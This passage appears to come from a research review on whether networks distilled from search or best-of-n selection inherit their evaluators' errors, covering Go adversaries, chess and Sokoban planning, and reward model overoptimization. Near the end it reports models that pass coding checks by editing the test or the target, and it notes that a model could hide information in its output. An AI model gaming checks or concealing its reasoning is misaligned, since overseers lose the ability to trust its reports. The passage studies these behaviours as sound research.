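To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the adversary's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary but did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78%. So the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

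The runner's inexperience with opponents lying down does not fully explain its losses. Opponents that moved randomly or did not move at all won less than 1% of these games. As with the scripted Go opponents, unfamiliar behaviour did little damage unless someone had optimized it against the victim.

The attack worked better in some settings than in others. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, where falling over loses the game, the adversaries knelt in the centre of the ring. They won 88%, 62% and 45% of games against three separately trained victims, but normal opponents did better than the adversaries against the second and third. The attack was much weaker against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its victim.

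The defense failed much as it did in Go. Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but newly trained adversaries won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner.

More recently, *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) froze search-free board game policies after self-play and trained a new opponent to beat each one. The table gives the new opponent's win rate against policies trained with plain self-play and with a variant that keeps pulling the policy towards a running average of its past versions.

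| Game | Plain self-play | Self-play with a running average |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi (3×4 board) | 25% | 43% |
| Hex (11×11 board) | 93% | 92% |

These policies were far from superhuman, so some of the attackers may have been better players. Savcı attributes the Hex results to a learner too weak for the game. Still, the Connect Four and Othello results suggest that, even without search, the way self-play updates a policy can greatly affect how exploitable it is.

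Self-play does not always leave a policy so easy to exploit. In Animal Shogi, the plain policy became steadily harder to beat as training went on. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar trend for Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Attackers earned an average reward of about 1.0 per round against an early version and less against later ones. A small attacking network may miss weaknesses that a larger one would find, so the drop in reward is better evidence that Solly improved than that it is safe from stronger attackers.

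Training without tree search can still involve a value estimate. Savcı's policies learned with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a value estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. But PPO does not compare many continuations and pick the one with the highest estimate, which is the step that makes search prone to the optimizer's curse. These results therefore show that self-play policies can have serious exploitable weaknesses without that step, but they can't show what caused the ring weakness.

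### Go networks trained on recorded games

A closer comparison is the convolutional Go network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games rather than on moves chosen by tree search. The original cyclic adversary beat it in 70% of games that began with a ring on the board.

Ju and colleagues also tested directly whether the networks misjudged the ring. An extra output predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. A confident prediction of the wrong owner therefore has a squared error of 4. Over 24 games containing rings, the convolutional network's average error was 2.58, and the network that mixed convolution with transformer blocks averaged 1.07. Twenty of the convolutional network's games and 11 of the mixed network's had an error above 1, which is possible only if the network assigned some points to the wrong player.

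So the ring weakness can arise without a training search and without self-play. After finding the weakness in a transformer, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. But the weakness also appeared with human games, which involved many different players. Both kinds of data contain few large rings, which would explain both results.

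We can't tell from the 70% figure whether the search used in KataGo's training reduced or increased its weakness, because Ju and colleagues' network was much smaller than KataGo's and the adversary did not have to build the ring first. A weak network also has more ordinary ways to lose. Ju and colleagues believe that training their mixed network by self-play might make it more resistant, but they did not try this on a full-size Go board.

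The other test by Ju and colleagues suggests that convolutional networks have trouble with some long-range patterns even when examples are plentiful. In a ladder, one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and whether the group escapes can depend on a stone far away. The pattern is common, and they collected about 1.7 million ladders from human games. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the group would escape. It was right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. Half the groups escaped, but 50% isn't an exact baseline for guessing because the test counted unsure answers as wrong.

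A network trained to imitate another program's games would be a more direct test of inheritance. In *Vision Transformers for Computer Go*, Sagri, Cazenave and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on a million of KataGo's self-play games. The policy learned to predict KataGo's moves, and the value output learned to predict KataGo's estimate of who was winning. This is close to pure distillation, since training included no game results to directly correct errors in that estimate.

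Sagri and colleagues' best transformer predicted KataGo's move in 54.3% of 50,000 new positions, compared with 52.5% for their best convolutional network. The transformer's value estimate had a mean squared error of 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the accuracy, speed and playing strength of network designs, but did not test ring positions or train an adversary.

Their accuracy figures could not have revealed the weakness. The test positions came from 50,000 different games, so at Wu's upper estimate of 0.1%, about 50 would come from games with a large, endangered ring. Even if the network were completely wrong in all 50, this would add only 0.001 to the average error. A network that copied KataGo's mistakes would also appear to be right, because KataGo supplied the answers used to score it.

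Having one of these networks play the 24 ring positions would show whether the blind spot survives distillation, but not that distillation caused it, because a network trained on the same games with their actual results might have the same blind spot.

### Why Go may understate evaluator exploitation

In self-play, both players use the same evaluator. Suppose it gives White +0.9 in a position whose true value for White is −0.5. White's search will favor moves that lead to this position, but Black's search will avoid it because the estimate for Black is −0.9. The game reaches the position only if Black has no option that its search rates higher.

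A planner acting alone has no such opponent. If a robot's evaluator overrates the result of a movement the robot can make, nothing in the task acts to stop the robot from making it.

An opponent's choices can remove most of the overestimate that comes from picking the highest estimate. Suppose 100 positions have equal true value, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that makes two choices in a row, each from ten options, can reach the position with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5 too high on average. Now suppose White makes the first choice and Black the second, using the same estimates. White picks the option whose worst outcome looks best, and the estimate of the final position is on average about 0.7 too low for White. If Black chooses first and White second, it is about 0.7 too high for White.

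Strong play in Go is weak evidence that a planner with no opponent could safely rely on an equally flawed evaluator, because much of the protection against the evaluator's errors in Go may come from an opponent that relies on the same false estimates.

The same protection can keep an error from being corrected. If Black always avoids a position that the shared evaluator overrates for White, White never loses from it, so no result lowers the estimate. An outside opponent with a better evaluator would allow the position, so the shared evaluator could be one reason why self-play lacks the positions that attackers use. A lone planner that acts on its overestimates would make the mistake sooner, but it could also learn from the result.

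The argument has limits. AlphaZero's exploration noise sometimes takes a game into positions that one player would otherwise avoid. An opponent may also be unable to avoid an overrated position, especially if the evaluator makes the same error about every alternative. In the example, the errors are independent, so Black nearly always has a reply that looks better.

### Does KataGo's own search favour the ring?

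If KataGo overrates rings of its own stones, its search should tend to build them when an opponent allows it. KataGo does build them in game after game. Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost, and KataGo had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them.

However, building the ring is often reasonable play. KataGo forms it by surrounding a weak enemy group, which is normally a good way to kill the group. In one of the games Pelrine won by hand, he arranged the stones so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move. In the adversary's win that he analyzed in detail, KataGo's decisive mistake was failing to save the ring, not building it.

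The value estimate can also favor the ring only slightly, because it is already above 99% for most of such a game. Even if KataGo's estimate for the ring-building move were 100%, it would exceed the estimate for another move at 99% by only 0.02 on the scale from −1 to +1. In a search with two moves, equal priors and a λ of 0.035, the formula of Grill and colleagues gives the ring-building move about 63% of the visits instead of 50%. KataGo's search also gives some weight to the expected margin of victory, which could increase this modest preference.

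Rings are rare in self-play, but this doesn't settle the question, because if KataGo's search strongly favored them, an opponent using the same network would also try hard to prevent them. Wang and colleagues mention that longer searches may build fewer rings, which would count against a strong preference, but they did not measure this.

The fact that KataGo builds the ring is therefore weak evidence that its search exploits its own evaluator. A better test would use pairs of positions in which the same move is equally good but closes a ring in only one. If KataGo's search consistently gave that move more visits when it closed a ring, the overestimate would be causing the search to favor it. The one-stone edits by Wang and colleagues suggest that such pairs would be easy to construct.

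### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons changes only the training search. The robots play a different game, and the Go networks differ from KataGo in size, data and training method.

There is some reason to expect search to teach the wrong moves in ring positions. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits per move, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won. The search ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. It failed to solve five positions from games lost with a million visits, even with a billion. These positions are harder than average because they came from lost games. But a training search of about 800 simulations would probably choose a losing move in many of them, and a policy trained to imitate that search would learn to play the losing move too.

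To measure this effect, researchers could start with a fixed set of games in which no search chose the moves, such as the human games that Ju and colleagues used. They would add a known share of ring positions, each played out to a result. Without these, the training set would contain too few rings for a faulty search to make much difference. They would then train three identical networks on the same positions. Each value estimate would learn from the same results, and only the policy's targets would differ:

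- Played moves: the policy learns the moves that the players chose.
- Ordinary search: the policy learns from an 800-simulation search whose evaluator misjudges rings.
- Corrected search: the policy learns from the same kind of search, but its evaluator has had extra training on rings.

Finally, they would train new adversaries against each network, using equal computation and several independent runs, and test each policy with and without run-time search.

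| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three networks are equally vulnerable to rings | Missing positions and the rule the network learned |
| Ordinary search leaves the policy more vulnerable than corrected search | The search passed evaluator errors into the policy |
| Both searches leave the policy less vulnerable than played moves | Training on search gave some protection |

The comparison between the two kinds of search is the most informative, because both policies learn from search and only the accuracy of the evaluator differs. The network trained on played moves would probably be a weaker player overall, so its losses would be harder to interpret.

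A less demanding first test could use ring positions like those of Ju and colleagues instead of new adversaries. With 720 games per network and win rates near 70%, a difference of about five percentage points would be detectable if the games were independent. Games from the same starting position are not independent, so the test would need many more than 24 positions. Training on a fixed set of games would also leave out each policy's influence on its later training data. To include that influence, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with networks that generate their own games, and record how often each network reaches a ring.

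## Does a policy trained on search still search inside its own network?

A policy that only recalls good moves can repeat the errors of the search that trained it, and it may generalize badly, but it doesn't select for overrated outcomes itself. If it learned to search inside its own network, it would again select for such outcomes, even in positions that the search never examined during training.

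There is some reason to expect learned search in a distilled policy, since working a few moves ahead may be the most accurate way to predict what the training search would choose. To show that a network searches, researchers would need evidence of four things:

- **Representation:** the network's internal activity contains information about future moves, not just the next one.
- **Causation:** altering that information changes the network's choice.
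- **Comparison:** the network represents alternative futures and chooses between them.
- **Score:** an internal quantity decides which alternative wins.

To establish that a network looks ahead, it is enough to show that it represents future moves and that these representations affect its choice of move. The network may look ahead along only one line of play, whereas search requires it to compare several lines and score them. Without a score, there is no value estimate to exploit.

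The best evidence comes from games. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's method. DRC is a network that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a chess transformer on the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

| | Leela's policy | DRC | DeepMind's chess transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Search visits | Reward alone | Evaluations by a search engine |
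| Representation | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Causation | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Comparison | Some evidence, for two lines | Yes, between competing routes | Done outside the network |
| Score | Not found | Partly | Predicted by the network, compared outside it |

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy without run-time search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a 15-layer transformer trained on tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network. From 900,000 chess puzzles with a single winning move, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Simple pattern recognition is less likely to be enough to solve these.

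The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. If the winning move became much less probable, the network's choice must have depended on information stored at that square.

Here each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the player's next turn after the opponent's reply. Patching the square where the third move would land at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 other squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

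Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting this connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a network with random weights.

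This is strong evidence, at least in difficult puzzles, that the network represents future moves and that these representations affect the move it chooses. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested a network on 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about half. When Cruz disrupted the network's processing of the square of one line's third move, the other line's first move often became more probable. The network's choice therefore depended on what would follow from each first move, as we would expect if it were comparing the two lines.

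However, a policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. The network could have assessed each line separately, without comparing them internally. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, and says the results could reflect either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. No one has found an internal score in Leela's policy.

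### When the network finds the winning move but plays another

Look-ahead does not always determine what the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer of Leela's network into its output stage to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the full network played a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules.

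Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square still had an outsized effect, and a classifier predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In nearly two-thirds of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first until the last layer's final computation.

The late layers appear to favour safe play. About 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move in 68% of the puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

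The policy does not appear to have copied these mistakes from search. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave the winning move 93.1% of the visits. If these positions had come up in training, they would have taught the policy the right move. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was also higher after the winning move than after the move the policy chose.

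A policy trained on search can make mistakes that neither the search nor the value estimate would make. The policy has probably learned to play cautiously, which works in most training positions but fails in some rare ones.

The study could not have found many cases of evaluator exploitation, though, because it selected puzzles in which a middle layer had already found the winning move. This excluded positions where look-ahead settled on an overrated line throughout the network. The value estimates also came from running the network separately on the later positions, so they do not show what score, if any, the policy used internally.

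### Planning learned from reward alone

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. DRC learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no search in training or at run time. It is a recurrent network, so it carries its internal state from one step to the next. The most studied version has three layers and runs them three times before each action.

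Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions traced routes across the board, usually linking boxes to targets.

To test whether the network's representation of a route affects what the player does, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations so that the network represented the long route. Depending on the layer they changed, the player took the longer path in 90% to 99% of levels, and pushed a box along the longer path in 56% to 81%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 28% to 34% of levels for the player's path and 4% to 32% for the box's.

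The routes also improved when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps before acting. In some examples, the network first represented a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are only individual cases.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) were more doubtful that the network searches. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but found no representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest value.

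A later study by an overlapping team changes that picture. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds a route:

1. Certain groups of activations each stand for a push in one direction. They become active next to boxes and targets.
2. The network's weights extend these activations square by square, forward from the box and backward from the target.
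3. A wall produces negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase its last part, so that an alternative can develop.
4. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

In a level with two equally good routes, the network first represented both, and then the slightly stronger one took over. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network compares routes, with activation strength acting somewhat like a score. They found the same basic structure in four other networks they trained separately.

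The score is crude. The player loses 0.1 points for each step, but the activations do not account for the length of a route. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects the box to the target sooner. This may help explain why the earlier study did not find a value for each plan.

The clearest case of learned search therefore comes from a network that never trained on search. Leela's look-ahead may have come from imitating tree search, but the Sokoban results show that planning can also develop without it. A policy trained without search may still search internally.

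### Chess without run-time search

A policy's strength is weak evidence of whether its network searches. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, with a 50-millisecond search for each evaluation. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations.

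The table compares it with Stockfish and compares two other programs with and without their run-time search. The Elo ratings come from a tournament between the programs.

| | Elo without search | Elo with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (policy) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero (policy) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
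| Transformer, compared with Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

The transformer also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans. Ruoss and colleagues did not look for future moves in its activations, so it could be using look-ahead, very good pattern recognition or both. Small versions with eight layers solved many more puzzles than versions with two or four layers and the same number of parameters. Extra layers could help with either, since they leave room for more steps of look-ahead and let a network recognize more complicated patterns.

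The transformer plays without search, but it still chooses moves by a learned score. For each legal move, the network predicts the win probability that Stockfish would assign, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If they were all equally good and the prediction errors were independent and normally distributed, the chosen move would be overrated by about two standard deviations of the error on average. The optimizer's curse can therefore affect a program even if it never looks beyond the next move.

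Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, without this comparison at run time. These networks solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for small networks that predicted the value of each move. Most of the difference seems to come from having many more training examples for move values.

The large transformer receives only the current position as input, so it can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and lead to a draw. It also made occasional tactical mistakes. In positions that were overwhelmingly winning, it sometimes switched between different ways of winning and failed to finish the game.

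This last failure came partly from the training data. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate that Stockfish found as a 100% chance of winning, so checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five had the same value. The transformer learned these values, which gave the program little basis for choosing the faster win. The flaw in the evaluations affected play without run-time search, but it made good moves look equal rather than making a bad move look best.

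### Has a network acted on a wrong internal score?

None of these studies shows a network choosing a bad action in normal operation because its internal score for that action was too high. Two of the Sokoban experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues come closest, but the researchers altered the network's internal state in both.

In one experiment, researchers changed the network's negative activations at a wall to positive ones. The network then stopped erasing its failed route and planned to push a box through the wall.

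In the other, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. The researchers started the network with all but two squares of each route filled in. The longer route's activation arrived stronger, and the network chose it. The six extra pushes would lower the score by only 0.6 points, compared with the 10 points for solving the level. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter.

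These experiments show that a misleading internal score can change the network's plan, and even make it prefer a worse route, but not how often this happens when nobody interferes.

Evaluator exploitation would require a bad route whose activations are too strong. The opposite error, in which a good route fails because its activations are too weak, occurs naturally on large boards. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, and on larger ones its activations fade along long routes before the two ends meet. It fails zigzag levels larger than 15×15, but it solved these levels up to 25×25 when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2.

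Such routes may well exist. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a small, seemingly irrelevant change to an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, and they can't yet explain why. An overrated route is one possible explanation. Running the same test in Leela would first require finding an internal score.

Even if a policy searches internally, it may exploit errors less than the search that trained it, because the optimizer's curse grows with the number of options compared and the evidence from Leela covers only two lines at a time. But nobody has measured how many lines Leela's network can compare, and a large, systematic error could distort a comparison between only two.

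### How much search fits inside a network

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that the design of current networks makes powerful internal search difficult. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can't run extra steps or open new branches as a tree search does.

A search that runs a 15-layer network once in each of 800 sequential simulations passes through 12,000 layers. Leela's policy has only 15 layers in which to choose a move. It can process several lines in parallel, but it has few opportunities to use what it found in one line to decide what to examine next. Cruz's finding that look-ahead fades around the seventh move is consistent with this limit.

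The argument makes a long search within a single forward pass unlikely, but a short one may still fit. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban.

Recurrence weakens the argument considerably. DRC runs nine layers at each step and carries the result forward, so after 50 steps its computation is 450 layers deep. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the player sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible push, and that the plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. Forcing the player to wait six steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%.

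A language model can do only limited computation in each pass through its network, but it can extend that computation by writing, because the text from one pass becomes input to the next. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning can carry out a computation up to a million layers deep. Conjecture recognizes this exception and notes that search could also develop across several passes if a model hid information in its ordinary output.

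Researchers have also looked for planning that a language model does not write down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links this kind of planning to model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between using a classifier to detect information about later text in a model's activations and finding places where changing the activations alters that text. A model could meet both standards by preparing a single continuation, without comparing it with any other.

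## Do language models keep the exploits of the evaluators that selected their training data?

Developers often choose a language model's training data by best-of-n selection, keeping only the answers an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator overrates some kind of answer, the training data will contain too many answers of that kind.

The main difference from Go is in what can show that the evaluator was wrong:

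| Evaluator | What could reveal an error |
|---|---|
| Value estimate in a board game | The result of the game, which the rules decide |
| Tests that check a computer program | A separate check that the model cannot alter |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | New human judgments of the answers it rates highly |

Losing games corrects a Go program's value estimate, but nothing in a language model's training corrects a reward model that overrates an answer. An online post, *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, explains that the problem would remain even if the developers' judgments were perfect. Judging every answer during training would cost too much, so developers use a reward model instead, and the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers.

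### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize a language model against a reward model before the quality of its answers falls. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its scores, called gold scores, as true quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

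They did this in two ways. One was best-of-n selection at run time. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, so that it writes a single answer with no selection afterwards. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. These curves fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

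R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the original model's answers. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 0.8 for the best of 4 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

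The reinforcement learning result is the most relevant to inheritance because the trained model's answers get worse by the gold standard as training continues, even though the model doesn't compare answers or consult the reward model when it responds. At the same proxy score, the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores. So a policy can learn to exploit an evaluator and keep doing so without any search. But this policy learned directly from the proxy's scores, so the result doesn't show how much exploitation a policy would learn by imitating selected answers.

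Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose that a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, 1 point above the mean in true quality. Stronger selection would still improve quality, but only half as much as it raises the score. For quality to fall, the proxy has to become less accurate as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on answers where the longer ones were better. It may keep favouring length well past the point where length helps. Imitating the selected answers would not average out this error, because long answers would be selected for almost every prompt.

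Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score fell. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

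Researchers later found the same rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. The language model itself then has to generalize from a limited set of judgments, and its mistakes take the place of the reward model's.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In a simplified model where the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, they proved that

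gain in true quality ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the prompt.

The dependence on M follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than finding the best of these. The expected maximum of 2pM normal draws is at most about σ·√(2 log(2pM)), the same slow growth that limits the winner's error in the optimizer's curse. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be about log(pM). Optimizing less misses improvements that the data could support, and optimizing more risks exploiting the proxy.

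They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the result is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

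Defending against exploitation by adding data takes many more comparisons, because √log M grows slowly. It rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To double the safe KL divergence, developers would need to roughly square the number of relevant comparisons.

The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about the quality of other answers, but real reward models are built to predict that quality. It also assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover the common practice of collecting new judgments on a model's latest answers.

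### What a distilled best-of-n model inherits

A language model that perfectly imitates best-of-n selection produces the same distribution of answers, so it has the same gold score and inherits both the improvement and the exploitation of the evaluator. Developers often repeat the process, and k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one selection from n^k answers if each imitation is exact.

The table shows what the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues would then imply, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 as illustrative values:

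| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | best of 64 | 1.15 |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 1.25 |
| 10 | best of about 1 million | 1.01 |
| 15 | best of about 1 billion | 0.49 |
| 20 | best of about 1 trillion | −0.18 |

The compute that best-of-n needs limits how far it can exploit a reward model, since no one would generate a trillion answers to a prompt at run time. Distillation removes this limit because each round needs only four answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues checked the curve only up to 60,000 answers, and the table's later rows extend it well past that. The table also assumes that no one updates the reward model between rounds.

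Sessa and colleagues found that the reward on a summarization task kept rising over repeated rounds of distilling the best of 2 or 4 answers, but levelled off when they distilled the best of 4, 8 or 16 answers only once. Their method, BOND, combines imitation of the winning answers with reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for its rank among other answers.

The reward in these plots comes from the same reward model that selected the answers, so it would rise whether the summaries were improving or only exploiting the reward model. Sessa and colleagues did not use a separate gold evaluator to find where over-optimization begins. There is some independent evidence that they stopped training in time, because Google's Gemma models, which they also trained with this method, improved on academic benchmarks and in side-by-side comparisons with other models.

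### Distilling tree search into a language model

Some developers start from a tree search instead of a set of finished answers. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, taught language models from searches in four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello:

1. For each game, they trained a network by self-play with a method descended from MuZero.
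2. The network played both sides from randomly chosen openings, with a 50-simulation search for every move. They recorded the chosen move, the visits and the value estimates.
3. A program replayed the recorded lines under the rules of the game and discarded any that did not work.
4. The program then turned each record into a written explanation of what the chosen move does, often with a comparison to the most visited alternative.

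This produced 15,600 training examples, a fifth of which were simple questions about the board. In one version of training, the language model imitated the explanations. In another, called self-distillation, it wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy of the model that could see the explanation rated each possible next token. The model learned to match those ratings without seeing the explanation.

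As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the self-distillation with moves from a simple rule-based program that does not search. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The mathematics score is the average of six benchmarks, and none of the games in the last column appeared in training.

| Training | Mathematics | Wins in new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% |
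| Imitation of search explanations | 30.3 | 20% |
| Self-distillation, rule-based program | 33.9 | 35% |
| Self-distillation, search | 36.6 | 45% |

Most of the improvement did not require search, since the rule-based program accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics. With Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, the search and the rule-based program produced the same win rate, and neither improved the mathematics score.

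The replay check can catch an illegal move or a false claim that a line wins, but it can't catch the kind of error that evaluator exploitation would produce, a legal move in the middle of the game that the value estimate overrates. The value estimate also affects the explanation, because the program compares the chosen move with the alternative only if the chosen move's estimated value is at least 0.05 higher or its replay reaches a better result. An overrated move is therefore more likely to come with an argument in its favour.

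Such errors probably exist, because the Connect Four network trained on only 500,000 steps of play. The AlphaZero program that Grupen and colleagues tested had far more training and still misjudged many Connect Four positions.

Molfetta and colleagues measured how well the language model's moves agreed with the search, and found that its wins were concentrated in games with high agreement. But the search used the same networks that had taught the model, so a copied overrated move would count as a success. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also often won with moves that the search did not prefer, so agreement is an imperfect measure of good play. Connect Four is a solved game, so comparing the moves of both the search and the language model with perfect play would directly reveal copied overrated moves.

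### When a few exploits pass the filter

An exploit is easiest to trace when the correct answer is quick to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer into one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the target or making the test accept everything. A separate calculation that the model can't change shows whether it solved the puzzle. Other researchers have documented the same kind of tampering in production training environments.

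Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common practice, they kept only the solutions that passed the test. This left 15,599, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were exploits. The filter could not remove these because they had passed the test by cheating.

They trained several smaller models to imitate these solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the same exploitable test as the reward. After imitation alone, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, some began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B eventually cheated more than 96% of the time, although neither had learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

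This is close to what the calculations for repeated selection predict. After imitation, the exploit was too rare to notice in an ordinary evaluation. Further optimization against the same evaluator then made it more common, because an exploit that always passes has an advantage over honest attempts that sometimes fail. Checking a distilled model's behaviour right after distillation could therefore miss an inherited exploit.

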